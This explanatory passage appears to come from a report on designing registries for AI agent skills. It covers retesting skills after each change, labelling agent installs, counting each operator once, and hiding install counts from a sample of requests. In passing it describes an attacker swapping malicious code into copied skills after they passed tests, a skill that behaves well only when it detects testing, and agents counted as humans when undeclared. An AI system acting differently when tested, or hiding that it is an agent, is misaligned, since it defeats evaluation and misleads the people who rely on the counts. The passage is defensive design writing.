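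Even a reliable test result can become outdated when a skill changes. Tests of the copied Paperclip skills would have found nothing malicious before the attacker changed them. A registry should therefore attach each result to an exact version and retest after every change. A skill might also behave well only when it detects a test, so registries would still need reports from real use.

### Labelling agents and counting operators once

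Some software already records whether an agent ran it. *Add AI coding agent detection telemetry* describes a change that makes Turborepo, a tool for building software, include the detected agent's name in its usage data. Turborepo mostly follows the same detection rules as Vercel's package, so the two report the same names. Neither tool uses this private data to label a public ranking of skills.

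These labels are reliable only if developers declare their agents honestly. Vercel asks developers to identify their agents through a setting called `AI_AGENT`, but its sample code labels every event without a detected agent as "human", so an undeclared agent counts as a person. "Unknown" would be a more accurate default. Labels would still help with agents whose developers are honest, and those developers probably have little reason to hide them, but a registry shouldn't give extra weight to "human" installs, because anyone can fake them.

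Counting each operator once limits how much one operator's agents can inflate a skill's popularity. If a company's 1,000 agents all run on one model and install the same skill, they add 1,000 to an ordinary count but provide only a few independent judgements. ClawHub's rule of counting logged-in users comes closest to this design. Counting each operator once discards some information if the agents each ran their own tests. An attacker can also open more accounts, but each one adds work or expense.

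A registry can also label installs without trusting anyone's declaration. It could hide the counts from a random 5% of requests and attach a code to each list it returns, then use the code on each install to tell whether the agent's list included the counts. Of 40,000 installs, about 2,000 would come from lists without counts. The registry could publish these separately as an estimate of each tool's share among agents not shown the counts, accurate to within about two percentage points. Some agents might look up the counts elsewhere. Agents on the same model could also share a preference, so the registry should report the results for each model.
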